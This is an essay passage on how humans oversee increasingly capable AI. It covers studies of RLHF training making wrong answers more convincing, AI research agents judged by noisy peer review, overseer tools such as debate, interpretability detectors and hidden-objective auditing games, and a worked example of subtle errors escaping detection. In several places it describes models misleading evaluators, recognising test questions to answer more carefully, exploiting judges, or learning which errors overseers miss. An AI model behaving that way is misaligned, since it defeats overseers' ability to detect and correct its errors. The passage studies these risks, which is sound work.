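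Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in training and that hiding the story from the scorer imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable because overseers of a very capable system will often lack information, but such a system would usually have that information, unlike the models in this experiment. The study is good evidence that training on approval can make errors more convincing when both the model and the scorer lack the information needed to tell what is true. It is weaker evidence about a model that has this information and could earn approval by answering correctly.

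### AI systems that do research

Developers increasingly give research to AI agents, and the results are usually judged by peer review, which is unreliable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

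Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They criticised the choice of data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. They knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

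This is close to a sandwiching experiment, because the authors had spent months on the same questions. People judging an agent's work on an unanswered question won't have that advantage.

Judging an AI system's work is simpler when a test can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on the same benchmarks. Each researcher had up to eight hours and no chance to revise a method after seeing its results, so comparing their methods with the agents' best favours the agents. Someone who understood none of the methods could still see from the scores which worked better on those tests.

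The scores would cover only the misbehaviour that the tests measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI safe can't be scored this way, and that AI systems could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if no system was trying to deceive them.

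### How overseers differ from lay users

Overseers have several tools that the patient lacks. For example, they can mix in questions whose answers they know and count the system's mistakes. But this works only for questions whose answers people can find out, so a good score may not carry over to questions beyond human ability. The count would also be misleading if the system could recognize the test questions and answered them more carefully.

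Overseers can also change how training rewards a system for being right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training by debate reduced models' tendency to exploit flaws in how they were scored. In another study they cite, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The patient can't retrain the model, though she can choose another chatbot or phrase her question neutrally. Overseers may not use these methods much yet either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

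A third tool is examining the model's internal calculations, which could help because its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. That model may not have represented its programs as wrong, in which case the detector would have had nothing to find. Researchers can also practise on models with deliberately planted faults. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective.

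The patient can ask a pharmacist, who knows more about verapamil than she does and can probably settle her question. Overseers of a system that exceeds every human expert would have no such person to ask. They also need to know how the system will behave across millions of conversations, while she needs only one answer.

A chatbot user has to carry out any check herself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary user may do a check wrongly, whereas formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by people's judgments. Suppose a false claim survives a check 30% of the time because the check is weak, and another 10% because the user makes a mistake. It would survive three independent checks about 6% of the time. Further checks help much less if she repeats the same mistake or the chatbot repeats the same error.

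Overseers' mistakes have wide effects because their judgments shape the next version of the system. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain obvious errors, which overseers catch 90% of the time, and another 2% contain subtle errors, which they catch 20% of the time. Overseers then catch 78% of all errors. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the total error rate falls from 12% to 3%, but overseers catch only 43% of the remaining errors. They would find errors in 1.3% of answers and, if they assumed they were still catching 78% of errors, would estimate the error rate at about 1.7%.

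The model in this example is much better than before and has no plan to deceive anyone. A system that learned to recognise which errors its overseers miss could do worse, by replacing obvious errors with subtle ones. In both cases the patient receives the model after this training, so most of the errors that reach her are ones that people trained to find errors have already missed.
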